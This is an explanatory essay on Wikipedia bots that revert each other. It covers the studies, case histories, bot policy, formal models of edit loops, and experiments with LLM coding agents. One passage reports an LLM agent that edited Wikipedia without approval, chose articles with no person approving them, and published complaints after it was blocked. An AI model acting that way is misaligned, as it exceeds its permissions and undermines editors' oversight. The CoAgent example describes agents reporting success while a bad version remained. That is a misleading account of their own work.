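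The same-page count is the better test for reversion loops, since a loop keeps changing the same text. But it can miss other kinds of disagreement. If one bot reverted another's edits on thousands of pages and the second bot never returned to them, the count would show every revert as unanswered.

### How reliable the estimates are

The 0.5% estimate depends heavily on treating all work on redirects and interwiki links as routine. According to Geiger and Halfaker's figures, 30,642 reverts were both quick and repeated, and the researchers set aside 26,887 of them because they concerned redirects or links. The case studies show how renaming a page can produce such reverts, but not that it produced all of them. Some link bots may have been following different naming rules, as the first study suggested.

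Even if all 30,642 of those reverts were conflicts, they would make up only about 5.5% of the reverts in articles, far less than the press coverage implied.

The conditions also excluded about half of the English reverts that the researchers had already identified as fights, leaving 1,722 of about 3,400 (1.39% of English reverts). The full 3,400 would be about 0.6% of article reverts in all seven languages, slightly more than the 0.5% estimated for all conflicts combined. Some of the excluded reverts may have been one-off repairs. In one case, a bot undid a mass of unnecessary edits by another bot that was already blocked. The 0.5% is therefore best understood as an estimate of quick, repeated exchanges.

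The estimates also combine all the years from 2001 to 2016, with no separate figure for the decade that the first study covered. Conflict may have been more common in that decade. English bots undid each other's edits much sooner in 2008 than in 2016, and the researchers suggested that this was partly because conflicts became rarer as editions developed stronger bot policies.

Both studies also missed partial reverts because they counted only identity reverts. An edit summary contains whatever the operator programmed the bot to write, so it may be wrong if the bot has a bug, as happened with Cyberbot II. The random checks reduce this risk but can't remove it.

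The researchers had also each taken part in Wikipedia for more than ten years. Halfaker was a principal research scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, and Geiger had previously worked there. These ties gave them some reason to defend Wikipedia's way of managing bots, though they disclosed them and published their code, data and samples for others to check. Their experience helped them recognise routine work that outsiders would have misread. They knew English Wikipedia best, and nearly all the fights they identified were there, so they may have missed some in other languages.

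None of these problems is large enough to support the claim that bots were constantly fighting. Reverts of other bots were at most 1% of bots' edits to articles, so even at the estimated 4% conflict rate, conflicts made up no more than about one edit in 2,500.

### Replies and later checks

Wikimedia UK, the charity that supports Wikipedia in Britain, did not reject the first study. In response to a Guardian article about it, the charity emphasised how useful bots are, but accepted that their rules had sometimes come into conflict and that some bots had changed or reverted thousands of edits by others as a result.

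Two researchers from the first study later moved much closer to the critics' view. "A new sociology of humans and machines", a 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, cites the second study and says that back-and-forth reverts between bots "rarely indicate direct opinion conflict". It attributes them to routine, productive maintenance or to conflicts between the bots' human owners. It still maintains that bots are more likely than humans to revert each other back and forth over long periods.

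Yasseri, one of the two, has since returned to the older interpretation. In *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, a handbook chapter from December 2024, he described pairs of bots that reverted each other for years without any human noticing or intervening. He didn't cite the second study. He attributed reverts between bots mainly to differences in their guidelines and instructions, but Xqbot and DarknessBot had the same instructions. He also repeated that the Portuguese rate was seven times the German one, but didn't mention that most of the difference came from how much the bots edited.

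Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, gave Wikipedia's bots as an example of how software agents may develop "persistent conflicts". They cited only the 2017 study for this.

Newer measurements are limited. In an article for GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota, undergraduates Abby Newcomb and Sokona Mangane examined four busy bots on English Wikipedia during the first three weeks of January 2019. They found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. One bot, RonBot, wrongly added footballers to a category for players with no listed position, and human editors reverted many of its edits. Another, AvicBot, mostly reverted itself as it updated lists.

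When people reverted AnomieBOT, which had been in the Central African Republic loop two and a half years earlier, they were usually disagreeing with other people. In articles, 93% of these reverts also undid another person's edit. This is useful evidence that reverts need context, but we can learn little from it about slow exchanges between bots, because Newcomb and Mangane counted only reverts within 24 hours. In the first study, successive reverts by two bots were typically a month apart.

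None of these studies measured what happened on Wikidata, though Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested in 2017 checking whether the link bots' conflict continued there. Moving the links to Wikidata removed one common cause of reverts, since bots no longer have to correct a separate copy in each edition. But two bots could still make conflicting edits about which articles cover the same subject.

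## Which bots really did fight, and what stopped them?

Geiger and Halfaker reconstructed four genuine fights between bots on English Wikipedia. One came from a bug, another came from an instruction that an administrator forgot to update, and the other two involved Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematics articles. Three of the fights ended when somebody noticed them and a developer made a small correction. One of these went unnoticed for a few days, and another for more than two years. The fourth fight reflected a disagreement between people, who debated it for two months before settling it.

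### Mathbot and FrescoBot

The longest fight was over link code that readers couldn't see. An editor links to a Wikipedia article by typing its title in double square brackets. If the link should display different words, the editor adds a vertical bar and those words after the title. FrescoBot corrected mistakes in this code, including links whose display words were the same as the title. For example, it would shorten `[[Xenocrates|Xenocrates]]`, a link to the article on the Greek philosopher, to `[[Xenocrates]]`. The link looked and worked as before.

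Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical index pages of mathematicians and mathematics topics. When an editor put an article in one of several mathematics categories, Mathbot added it to the right list as a link with the name on both sides of the bar. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened these links, and Mathbot's next daily update lengthened them again. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012, for 41 reverts, until someone raised the problem on a talk page (a discussion page) and a developer fixed it.

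Because Mathbot ran much more often, its version was almost always the current one. If the 41 reverts alternated, FrescoBot made about 20 of them, and each lasted a day at most, so the shorter links were on the page for at most about 20 days out of 900. Most days, a reader of the list would have had no reason to suspect that two bots kept changing it.

Geiger and Halfaker are inconsistent about what the number 41 counts, both here and in the fight over the Central African Republic article. Their accounts of the individual fights give 41 reverts in all, but in another passage they write that each bot reverted the other 41 times, which would make 82. The total is more likely to be 41. Their page-by-page tally treats two reverts as one revert and one reply, so it adds both bots' reverts together, and its highest number is 41. FrescoBot's schedule also supports the smaller total, because a visit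 every month or two gives 15 to 30 visits in two and a half years, too few for FrescoBot alone to have made 41 reverts.

Even so, the bots probably undid each other's edits more than the 41 times counted. The hash test would have missed every update in which Mathbot lengthened the links and also added a new article, so the lists that changed most often would have produced the fewest recorded reverts. The 41 recorded reverts also seem to come from just one of the 54 pages.

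### Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT

The reverts came much faster on the Central African Republic article, where AnomieBOT kept restoring reference text that Cyberbot II kept deleting. For four days in July 2016, one bot reverted the other about every two hours and twenty minutes. The same bug led to 35 reverts on the article about the songwriter Rico Love and 31 on the article about the broadcaster Dougie Vipond. All 15 pages together had 396 reverts, an average of about 26 each.

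Several Wikipedians noticed the deletions, even though Cyberbot II's edit summaries still described each one as a rescued source, and complained to the bot's developer. The developer switched the bot off, fixed the bug, restarted the bot and posted a short note about what had gone wrong. The two bots' developers had no disagreement, and AnomieBOT needed no changes.

AnomieBOT's repairs limited the harm to readers by restoring the missing text. They may also have made the bug easier to spot, because the page histories filled up with dozens of entries from the same two accounts. Without those repairs, Cyberbot II would have damaged each reference only once, under a reassuring edit summary.

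### RussBot and Cydebot

In August 2009, two bots moved articles about video games back and forth between two categories. Until then, articles about Super Nintendo games belonged in "Super NES games". Another category, "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games", had a tag that redirected to the shorter name. If an editor used the longer name by mistake, RussBot moved the article to "Super NES games".

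On 20 August, Wikipedians decided to use the full name instead. An administrator posted an instruction for Cydebot, which carries out such decisions, and Cydebot moved the articles. The administrator forgot to remove the old redirect tag, so RussBot still treated the full name as a mistake and moved all the articles back. Cydebot soon moved them again.

RussBot's developer was watching the bot closely and noticed the problem without anyone complaining. Removing the tag ended the fight, with no change to either bot's code. The developer then wrote to Cydebot's developer to recommend an update that would prevent a repeat. Geiger and Halfaker call this a "short revert war" but don't say how long it lasted or how many reverts it involved.

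They first list it among the cases that aren't conflicts between bots, but later count it as a bot fight and describe it as a clash between two developers' procedures. The fault was in the administrator's instructions to the bots, though, because the procedures would have worked together if the administrator had updated both instructions.

### Mathbot and the link-fixing bots

While looking into Mathbot's fight with FrescoBot, Geiger and Halfaker found a more serious one. Mathbot's lists also contained links to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which help readers choose between articles with similar names. WikiProject Mathematics, whose volunteers coordinate work on mathematics articles, wanted these pages included because it used the lists as an index of everything in its field. But English Wikipedia's guidelines discourage direct links to redirects and disambiguation pages. Members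 of WikiProject Disambiguation ran several bots that corrected such links, and Mathbot's next update put the old ones back.

A member of WikiProject Disambiguation noticed and wrote to Mathbot's developer. The developer insisted that the lists were useful and asked the other developers to program an exception for them. They refused, arguing that lists for a group's internal use shouldn't be among the encyclopedia's articles.

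The argument moved to WikiProject Mathematics' talk page and then to a separate page with an informal vote, which the participants advertised widely to bring in outsiders. Dozens of people took part, and for some it became personal. After two months and about 17,500 words, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines when editing lists that appeared as articles, and would keep separate lists on WikiProject Mathematics' own pages for the mathematicians.

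The agreement worked because one set of pages had been serving two purposes, as a guide for readers and as a worklist for editors, and the two groups could separate those purposes. Switching off either side's bots would have stopped the reverts without settling the disagreement. The exception that Mathbot's developer wanted would have done the same, unless the other side had accepted it.

### How people noticed the fights

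| Bots | Cause | How long it lasted | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT | Bug | Four days on the worst page | Several Wikipedians | Cyberbot II's developer fixed the bug |
| RussBot and Cydebot | Inconsistent instructions | Short, no figure given | RussBot's developer | The developer removed an outdated tag |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Opposed procedures | Two and a half years | Someone on a talk page | A developer changed a bot |
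| Mathbot and the link-fixing bots | Opposed aims | No figure for the reverts; two months of debate | A member of WikiProject Disambiguation | The two groups agreed on separate lists |

Geiger and Halfaker sort the fights differently, using a scheme from research on teams whose members work in different places. The scheme has three types of conflict, which are conflicts over what to do, conflicts over how to do it, and personal conflicts. They place Mathbot and FrescoBot in the "what to do" group, though they also write that the developers had no fundamental disagreement. "Opposed procedures" seems a better description, since both bots produced working links to the same articles and differed only in how they wrote the links.

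People seem to have responded fastest to visible damage. Cyberbot II's bug broke references in articles that people were reading, and several complained. FrescoBot and Mathbot's edits didn't change how the page looked, and nobody raised the issue for more than two years. Pace probably mattered too, since forty-one reverts in four days dominate a page's recent history, whereas the FrescoBot loop added a pair of entries every month or two. We can't tell from these cases which factor mattered more, because the fast fight was also the damaging one.

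In all four cases, a person noticed the problem. An automatic check for violations of the three-revert rule could have flagged Cyberbot II, but it would have missed FrescoBot, which made at most about one revert a month there and so never came near the limit of three in 24 hours.

### Approval for each task

English Wikipedia's rules do more to help people stop a misbehaving bot than to prevent two bots from clashing. Under its bot policy, a committee called the Bot Approvals Group approves each bot task. Its members have experience writing and running bots, and other editors have a week to comment on each candidate for membership.

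An operator's request must describe exactly what the bot will do and show that other editors want it done. A member of the group then usually authorises a short trial, during which the operator must check the bot's edits and fix any mistakes. In a talk page discussion archived in *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), one editor put the usual trial at 50 or 100 edits. The group can skip the trial if a task is simple and uncontroversial.

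Approval covers only the task in the request. Operators can make small improvements without asking again, but a completely new task usually needs a new request. Addbot's removal of interwiki links, for example, was the 32nd task its operator had applied for under that account. Geiger and Halfaker mention research by Claudia Müller-Birn and colleagues on a bot in the German edition whose developer went beyond the approved task and started a controversy.

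Some reviews have been more thorough than others. In *Critical Point of View*, Geiger describes the approval in December 2006 of HagermanBot, which added signatures to unsigned comments. One member of the group asked for a demonstration and some technical information, and approved the bot about 24 hours later. No other editor joined the discussion. The bot then caused an intense dispute.

Even a careful review could easily miss a future fight. In a trial of FrescoBot's link corrections, every edit would have looked right, because Mathbot didn't reverse them until its next daily update. To spot the conflict, reviewers would have had to recheck the same pages a day later or already know how Mathbot wrote its links. The policy doesn't require anyone to compare a new task with those of existing bots, although people can raise possible clashes in the discussion. Approval also doesn't rule out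 later bugs, as Cyberbot II showed.

### Operators and blocks

Under the policy, people who have a problem with an approved bot should contact its operator first. As a condition of running the bot, operators must answer questions and complaints promptly and politely. They can't rely on email or an outside site that requires separate registration, such as GitHub. They also can't reply from the bot's account. Geiger and Halfaker report that operators who ignore complaints can lose their approval.

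Operators are usually easy to find, because a bot's page must name its operator and many bots are named after their operators. For example, Cyde runs Cydebot, Xqt runs Xqbot and Cyberpower678 runs Cyberbot. Geiger and Halfaker argue that researchers should study a bot and its developer as a single unit, because the developer also has to defend the bot, fix it and deal with other developers. The four fights support this, since in each one the bots had no programmed way to end the fight and the people responsible for them had to step in.

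Some disputes are too big for the operators to settle. The Bot Approvals Group can reconsider a task, revoke its approval or add conditions, but it has no authority over how operators behave. Complaints about their behavior go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures, which can end with the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that acts as a kind of supreme court.

Stopping a bot is much quicker. Many bots have a stop button on their page, which people should try first. If there isn't one, or it's urgent, anyone can ask an administrator to block the account. Any administrator can do this, and English Wikipedia had about 1,250 of them in 2017. A block works even if the operator is asleep or has left Wikipedia, and the administrator doesn't need to understand the bot's code.

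An administrator can end a loop between two bots by blocking either one, but the choice matters. If someone had blocked AnomieBOT in July 2016, the reverts would have stopped with the references still broken. Cyberbot II's edit summaries made that bot look like the one doing the repairs, so the administrator would have needed to compare the versions. Geiger and Halfaker don't mention a block in any of the four fights.

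Administrators do block unapproved bots. In March 2026, Wikipedia blocked an LLM agent called TomWikiAssist because it had no approval. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent then published several blog posts complaining about the ban. In the posts quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, the agent acknowledged that it had no approval. It said that someone had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles and made changes without a person approving them. If the posts are accurate, it edited for weeks before anyone flagged it.

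In Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed Wikipedia's new restrictions on LLM-generated text that month, also raised the problem of scale, saying that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". The approval rule gave editors clear grounds for the block, but it couldn't stop an unapproved agent from starting to edit.

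### Edit summaries, speed limits and tags

Several smaller rules make bots easier to supervise. For instance, bots must leave informative edit summaries, although Cyberbot II's summaries were misleading while it had its bug.

The policy also limits bots to 20 edits a minute unless they have explicit approval, and tasks that aren't urgent should run slowly enough for people to review the edits. In 2017, Tsvetkova and colleagues reported a lower usual limit of one edit every ten seconds.

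The 2008 discussion shows why editors wanted such limits. One of them, Kaldari, had checked a list of recent changes and found that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. He or she suggested a limit of five edits a minute for a new bot's first 1,000 edits. The faulty bot had been making about eight a minute, well within the policy's limit of 20.

Speed limits reduce the damage a faulty bot can do before someone stops it, but they do little to prevent loops. A single bot could make 396 edits within 20 minutes at the permitted rate. Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT took several days to revert each other that many times across 15 pages, and FrescoBot was even slower.

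The bot policy's rule against trivial edits is more relevant to the FrescoBot loop. Bots shouldn't normally make purely cosmetic edits, which change a page's code without affecting readers or the running of the site. They may include such changes in a more substantial edit, and editors can agree on exceptions. Deleting a repeated name from a link would probably count as cosmetic. Undoing a cosmetic edit also counts as cosmetic, and the policy advises people to contact the bot's operator instead.

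If both bots had followed this rule, FrescoBot would have shortened the links only when it had something more important to fix on the page, and Mathbot would have lengthened them only when it had an article to add or remove. They could still have undone each other's work, but less often.

An editor can keep a bot off a page by adding a tag called "Bots" to the page's text, if the bot checks for it. A similar tag marks a page that someone is rewriting. Clean-up bots that recognise this tag may ignore it once two hours have passed since the last edit, so a forgotten tag doesn't keep them away forever.

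Geiger traces the idea of opting out to the dispute over HagermanBot. Wikipedia already expected people to sign their comments, and editors sometimes added missing signatures by hand, days or weeks later. Many people objected when HagermanBot began adding them immediately and every time. The compromise was to let people opt out. One administrator summed up the principle as "bots ought to be better behaved than people".

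However, bots don't have to check for these tags, which the policy lists among features that operators "may wish" to add. A tag also doesn't help until someone knows there is a problem. Tags on Mathbot's 54 index pages could have kept FrescoBot away if it checked for them, but by the time anyone knew to add them, the developer could just as easily fix the bot.

### Had Wikipedians already found every fight?

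Geiger and Halfaker wrote in 2017 that they had found no conflict between bots that Wikipedians hadn't already identified and resolved, and that they knew of none still going on. They take this as evidence that Wikipedia governs its bots well, because some conflict is inevitable and good governance depends on how people deal with it.

All four fights fit the claim, but that result depends on when the study was done. At the start of 2012, researchers would have found FrescoBot and Mathbot still undoing each other's edits after about 20 months, with nobody aware of it. Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that fights took a long time to resolve in rare cases, but we can't tell how rare from only four detailed histories.

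Their method also made known fights easier to recognise, because they judged whether a revert was a conflict by reading what developers and other editors had written about it. A fight that nobody noticed would have left no complaint or apology. But they also searched the data for unusual patterns, which could reveal fights nobody had discussed, so their claim is stronger than if they had only reviewed complaints.

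Still, they couldn't trace every suspicious revert to a known fight. Of the 3,007 quick, repeated reverts behind their lower estimate, 1,732 belonged to fights they had identified. The other 1,275 either had "revert" in the edit summary or matched none of their categories. Many may have been routine, but some could have come from fights that no one discussed. Only 10 of the 1,732 were outside English Wikipedia, all in German, so we can learn little from the claim about other languages.

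It is easier to defend the weaker claim that Wikipedians dealt quickly with the fight that visibly damaged articles, and eventually with one that didn't. The FrescoBot loop went unnoticed for so long partly because it did so little harm. It wasted a few dozen edits on the page where the researchers counted them, and readers saw the same links throughout. A slow loop that put a wrong date or figure into an article would be more worrying, and Wikipedia's bot policy doesn't guarantee that anyone would notice it sooner.

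## Why do two well-meaning programs keep undoing each other?

Two programs can undo each other's edits indefinitely if each follows a reasonable rule but no version of the page satisfies both rules. A small illustrative model, simpler than real bots, shows when this happens, how quickly the reverts accumulate and what would end them.

### Two rules and two versions of a page

Think of a program as a rule that takes the current state of a page and returns the state the page should be in. If the two are the same, the program leaves the page alone. FrescoBot and Mathbot, which spent two and a half years shortening and lengthening the same links, then look like this:

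| Link now | After FrescoBot runs | After Mathbot runs |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | Long |
| Short | Short | Long |

FrescoBot changes the long link to the short one, and Mathbot changes it back, so each bot always has something to change after the other runs.

The same reasoning works for pages with many possible states. If running a program twice in a row has the same effect as running it once, each program would leave the page alone right after its own turn. If there is no state that both would leave alone, the other program must then change the page, so every turn produces an edit. On a page with a limited number of possible states, the programs must eventually return to an earlier one. With unlimited states they may never do so, as with the two Amazon pricing bots that kept raising a textbook's price.

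One exception can end the loop. Suppose FrescoBot's developer programs it to skip Mathbot's index pages:

| Link now | After FrescoBot runs, with the exception | After Mathbot runs |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | Long |
| Short | Short | Long |

Both bots now leave the long link alone, so the page settles the next time Mathbot runs.

A loop therefore needs three conditions. The programs must edit the same part of the page, their edits must never produce a version that both would leave alone, and both must keep running with no signal to stop.

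Two programs can keep undoing each other even when some state would suit both, if neither can produce it. Suppose FrescoBot skips any page with a certain tag. A tagged page with long links would suit both bots, but neither adds tags, so the loop continues until a person adds one. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built similarly structured coding tasks for LLM agents, in which two requests conflict over the same code although some version of it would satisfy both. An agent that knows about only one request may have no reason to write that version.

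The model also explains why Xqbot and DarknessBot weren't in a loop. They ran the same code, so any redirect that suited one suited the other. A complete reference with an archive link would have suited both Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT, but the bug made Cyberbot II reject complete references.

### Database rules that trigger each other

Database researchers worked on this problem before Wikipedia existed. An "active" database has rules that automatically perform an action when a certain event happens and a condition holds, and that action may trigger another rule.

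*Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* (Lee and Ling, 1999) gives an example with two rules about pay. One raises an employee's salary whenever the employee's allowance goes up. The other raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whose salary goes up. If someone in that department gets a raise, the two rules trigger each other forever. Pay only rises, so neither rule undoes the other's work, but each action triggers the next, as in a reversion loop.

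No general method can tell, for every possible set of rules, whether it will eventually stop. But a simple test can prove that some sets will. Each rule is a point in a diagram, with an arrow to every rule that its action could trigger. If no path of arrows leads back to where it started, the rules always stop. Lee and Ling credit this test to earlier work on a database rule system called Starburst.

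A path that does lead back isn't necessarily endless. Lee and Ling describe a rule that can trigger itself. Whenever a new pair of numbers starts with 1, the rule adds another pair, the old pair's second number followed by a zero. Adding (1, 1) leads to (1, 0), which leads to (0, 0). The rule then stops because (0, 0) doesn't start with 1.

To find such cases, Lee and Ling follow the path around and combine the conditions each step requires. If another round would require a contradiction, such as a number both above and below 1, the path can't continue. FrescoBot and Mathbot have no such contradiction. FrescoBot turns long links into short ones and Mathbot turns short links into long ones, so each edit creates the condition for the next.

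Commercial databases use a cruder solution, a fixed limit on how many times rules can trigger each other. *A dynamic approach to termination analysis for active database rules* points out that this limit can also stop rules that were working correctly, and proposes one that adapts to how the rules have behaved before.

A limit on one chain of rules wouldn't have stopped FrescoBot and Mathbot. Each bot finished its run normally and started a new one a day or a month later. To catch a loop like theirs, a limit would have to count reverts across separate runs.

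### Controllers that fight over one setting

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software on groups of machines, relies on programs called controllers. Each controller repeatedly compares part of the system with a goal and corrects any difference. Liu, Lim and colleagues (2023) note in *Kivi* that the controllers share information about the system's state but have no agreed overall goal. The researchers built a tool, also called Kivi, that models the controllers and searches for bad outcomes across the different orders in which they might act.

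One of the failures they collected involved five machines and ten copies of a program, each in a unit called a pod. Three controllers took part:

- The deployment controller kept ten pods running.
- The scheduler chose a machine for each new pod. It tried to spread the pods evenly across the machines, and also across the two kinds of machine, but it could compromise.
- The descheduler removed pods when their placement broke those two spreading rules, and it did not compromise.

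No placement of ten pods could satisfy the descheduler's rules. An even spread puts two pods on each of the five machines. The machines are of two kinds, and five can't be divided equally, so one kind always has at least two more pods than the other. The rules allowed a difference of only one, so the descheduler kept removing pods, the deployment controller kept replacing them, and the scheduler kept placing the replacements.

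Kivi reproduced this loop with three machines and six pods. The same arithmetic applies, because two pods on each machine puts four on one kind of machine and two on the other. Another loop needed one machine and one pod, which the settings both assigned to that machine and barred from it. In four of the eight cases that Liu and colleagues tested, the system went back and forth, and none of the four needed more than three machines and six pods. This shows that even a very small system can loop, but not how common loops are, because the researchers chose cases with complicated interactions.

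Kubernetes users still run into this problem. Strimzi, which manages the Kafka messaging system on Kubernetes, could get into a loop with Kyverno, a tool that enforces policies (Strimzi, 2026). If Kyverno added a note to every record in the system, Strimzi would detect the change and rebuild each record from its own settings. That would erase the note, so Kyverno would add it again.

The project solved the problem by reducing the overlap. Kubernetes can track which program manages each field of a record. With this feature on, Strimzi's software updates only its own fields and leaves Kyverno's note alone. The two programs had never needed different values for the same field. Strimzi's software had been deleting the note only because it replaced the whole record.

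Tracking ownership helps less when two programs need different values for the same field. Kubernetes rejects the conflicting change and reports a conflict, but the program can force it through, as Strimzi's software does after logging a warning. Kubernetes' official documentation, *Server-Side Apply*, strongly recommends that controllers always force changes to objects they own and manage. *Advanced Server Side Apply* (2022), a Kubernetes blog post, explains that a controller "probably doesn't know what to do" about a competing value. If two controllers both treat the field as their own and follow this advice, they'll keep overwriting each other, although the conflict will be easier to spot.

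### Loops and races

People often confuse loops with races. In a race, two programs collide because at least one is acting on outdated information. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this information a stale view and records an example with two LLM agents on Kubernetes.

A faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to make a trial copy of one of them, called "geo", with whatever version geo was running.

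| Time | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Before 4.5 seconds | A listed the services and found three to repair |
| 4.5 seconds | B checked geo, which still had the bad version |
| 6.1 seconds | B created the trial copy with the bad version |
| 8.2 seconds | A repaired the three services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad version. A found the copy in its final check but treated it as outside the task. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A would have found four services to repair.

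This suggests we can tell the two problems apart by running the programs one at a time and having each read the current state before it acts. Doing so will stop a race but not a loop. Mathbot could read the page correctly and still undo FrescoBot's work, because its rule required it to lengthen short links.

For the same reason, a common protection against races doesn't stop loops. Many systems reject a program's change if the record has changed since the program read it. Kubernetes (2022) gives the example of ten programs that all read a record and try to update it at once. One succeeds and the other nine try again, then eight, and so on, for up to about 50 attempts in total. In a slow loop, each program reads the record long after the other has changed it, so every change passes the check.

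The Kubernetes documentation gives an example of a conflict over one setting. A user sets the number of copies of a program to three in a configuration file, then turns on an autoscaler, a controller that changes that number to match demand. Whenever the user applies the file again, the number goes back to three, and the autoscaler may change it again, which could become a loop.

The user can prevent it by deleting the number from the file. But if the user applies the new file before the autoscaler has set a number, Kubernetes falls back to its default of one copy, which may be too few. This is a race, because the result depends on whether the user or the autoscaler acts first. The simplest solution is to delete the number from the file only after the autoscaler has set its own.

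### How fast a loop runs

In each cycle of a two-version loop, each program reverts the other once. If both programs run on a schedule, the slower one determines how long a cycle takes, because the faster one has nothing to undo until the slower one has edited. The expected number of reverts is therefore about 2 × D / T, where D is how long the loop lasts and T is the time between the slower program's runs.

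For FrescoBot and Mathbot, D is about 30 months and T is one to two months, which predicts 30 to 60 reverts. Geiger and Halfaker counted 41, which would mean FrescoBot visited about every six weeks. The predicted range is wide, so this is only a rough check.

If Mathbot had run every hour instead of every day, the number of reverts would have been about the same, but the short links would have lasted an hour at most.

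We can also use the formula to estimate a bot's schedule when we don't know it. Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT made 41 reverts on one page in four days, or one cycle of two reverts every 4.7 hours. If both ran on a regular schedule, the slower one probably returned to the page about that often.

Some programs respond to changes instead of running on a schedule. When two of them undo each other's edits, the length of each cycle is the sum of their response times. If each responds within a second, they would make at least 60 reverts in a minute, more than the total recorded for FrescoBot and Mathbot.

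### Programs that reverse only some of the time

So far, each program has always undone the other's change. An LLM agent might reverse a change on one run but accept it on another. Suppose each agent reverses the other's last change with probability r, independently on each turn, and the exchange ends the first time an agent accepts a change.

The chance of at least one reversal is r, the chance of at least two is r², and so on. Adding these together gives the expected number of reversals:

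r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

| r | Expected reversals | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | About 1 in 170,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 90% |

Small differences in r matter when r is close to 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 means 11 times as many reversals, yet a short experiment could easily miss the difference. In about a third of ten-trial experiments, an agent with an r of 0.9 would reverse every time.

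The two agents may also have different probabilities of reversing each other's edits, a and b. If the agent with probability a has the first chance to reverse, the expected number of reversals is a(1 + b) / (1 − ab). Suppose a conventional bot that always reverses (a = 1) meets an agent that reverses 30% of the time (b = 0.3). They would make about 1.9 reversals on average, so one agent that usually accepts the other's edit is enough to keep most exchanges short.

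These formulas can be badly wrong if the turns aren't independent. For example, an agent might always reverse in half of its disagreements and never in the other half. Its average r is 0.5, which predicts one reversal per disagreement. But if the other agent behaves the same way in the same cases, half of their disagreements will never end. This could easily happen with LLM agents, because an agent given the same instructions and file may well make the same choice again.

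Memory also affects how long the exchange lasts. An agent that remembers restoring the same line three times might stop and ask for help, or it might decide that something is broken and try harder to restore it. If r started at 0.9 and halved after each reversal, the expected number of reversals would be about 1.4 instead of 9. If r rose each time, the exchange would last longer than the formula predicts.

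Finally, a schedule may restart the task after an agent has accepted a change. Suppose two agents take turns indefinitely, and each leaves its own version alone. The agent whose version is missing then gets another chance to restore it every second turn. On average, there is one reversal every (2 − r) / r turns. With an r of 0.3, that is about 18 reversals in 100 turns, compared with an average of 0.43 in total if the first refusal had ended the exchange. A low r makes the reversals less frequent but doesn't stop them.

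Whether human editors revert each other can depend on an article's recent history. In *Collective Phenomena and Non-Finite State Computation in a Human Social System*, DeDeo (2012) studied the ten most-edited articles on English Wikipedia. In eight of them, a revert became less likely as more edits passed without one. The chance was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of edits since the last revert, so the fourth edit after a revert was about half as likely to be another revert as the first, and the sixteenth about a quarter as likely.

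The effects can also last for months. DeDeo (2016), in *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia*, found that 62 heavily edited pages switched between periods of higher and lower conflict that lasted 190 days on average. Surprisingly, runs of consecutive reverts were more typical of the calmer periods. In the higher-conflict periods, editors more often made a change that someone immediately rejected, and many of those changes were vandalism. Both studies measured reverts by everyone who edited a page, so we can't use them to find the value of r for two people in a dispute.

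## Do LLM agents overwrite each other's work in experiments?

Yes, LLM agents sometimes overwrite each other's work, even when one program could satisfy both sets of instructions. In the experiment closest to a bot fight, the second agent removed at least half of the first agent's new lines in 23% of hand-offs on tasks that researchers designed to collide. But the agents took at most four turns, too few to show whether they would have kept undoing each other's work the way Mathbot and FrescoBot did.

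### The ParallACT tasks

The experiment used ParallACT, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that Mediratta and colleagues built from 11 open-source software projects. Each of its 155 tasks has a copy of a project and two requests, written as if by two programmers who hadn't spoken to each other. Each request goes to a different agent. The agents succeed jointly if the final code passes both requests' automatic tests, which the agents normally can't see.

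There are two kinds of task:

- **Contradictory tasks (85).** Both requests change the same piece of code, and the obvious solution to one gets in the way of the other.
- **Complementary tasks (70).** One request produces something that the other uses, so the two agents' code has to agree on details such as names and formats.

Every pair of requests in the "contradictory" tasks has a joint solution, so the name is slightly misleading. The researchers kept a contradictory task only if each request's reference solution passed its own tests, the two solutions failed when combined mechanically, and a third solution, written for both requests, passed all the tests.

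The first request in each task comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing collection of real programming problems. The researchers wrote the second request for 27 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote it for the other 128. The researchers checked each of those 128 by hand.

They tested seven combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Three models with downloadable weights (Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash) attempted all 155 tasks in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

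### Two requests for one function

One contradictory task concerns Ansible, a tool for managing computers automatically. Ansible has a function that checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name.

Request A was to make the function behave the same way in Python 2 and Python 3. The function should always reject names with letters outside the basic English alphabet, such as "křížek", and the reserved words True, False and None. Request B was to add an option to accept names joined by dots, such as "foo.bar", as long as each part is a valid name.

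When two Opus 4.8 agents worked at the same time, A's agent rewrote the inside of the function without adding the option. B's agent added the option but kept the old inside:

| Text to check | A's version | B's version | What both requests need |
|---|---|---|---|
| křížek | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| foo.bar, with the option on | Error, because there is no such option | Accepted | Accepted |

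Each agent's version passed that agent's tests. But both agents had changed the same lines, so Git, the version-control program, reported a conflict. No automatic merge of the two versions passed both sets of tests.

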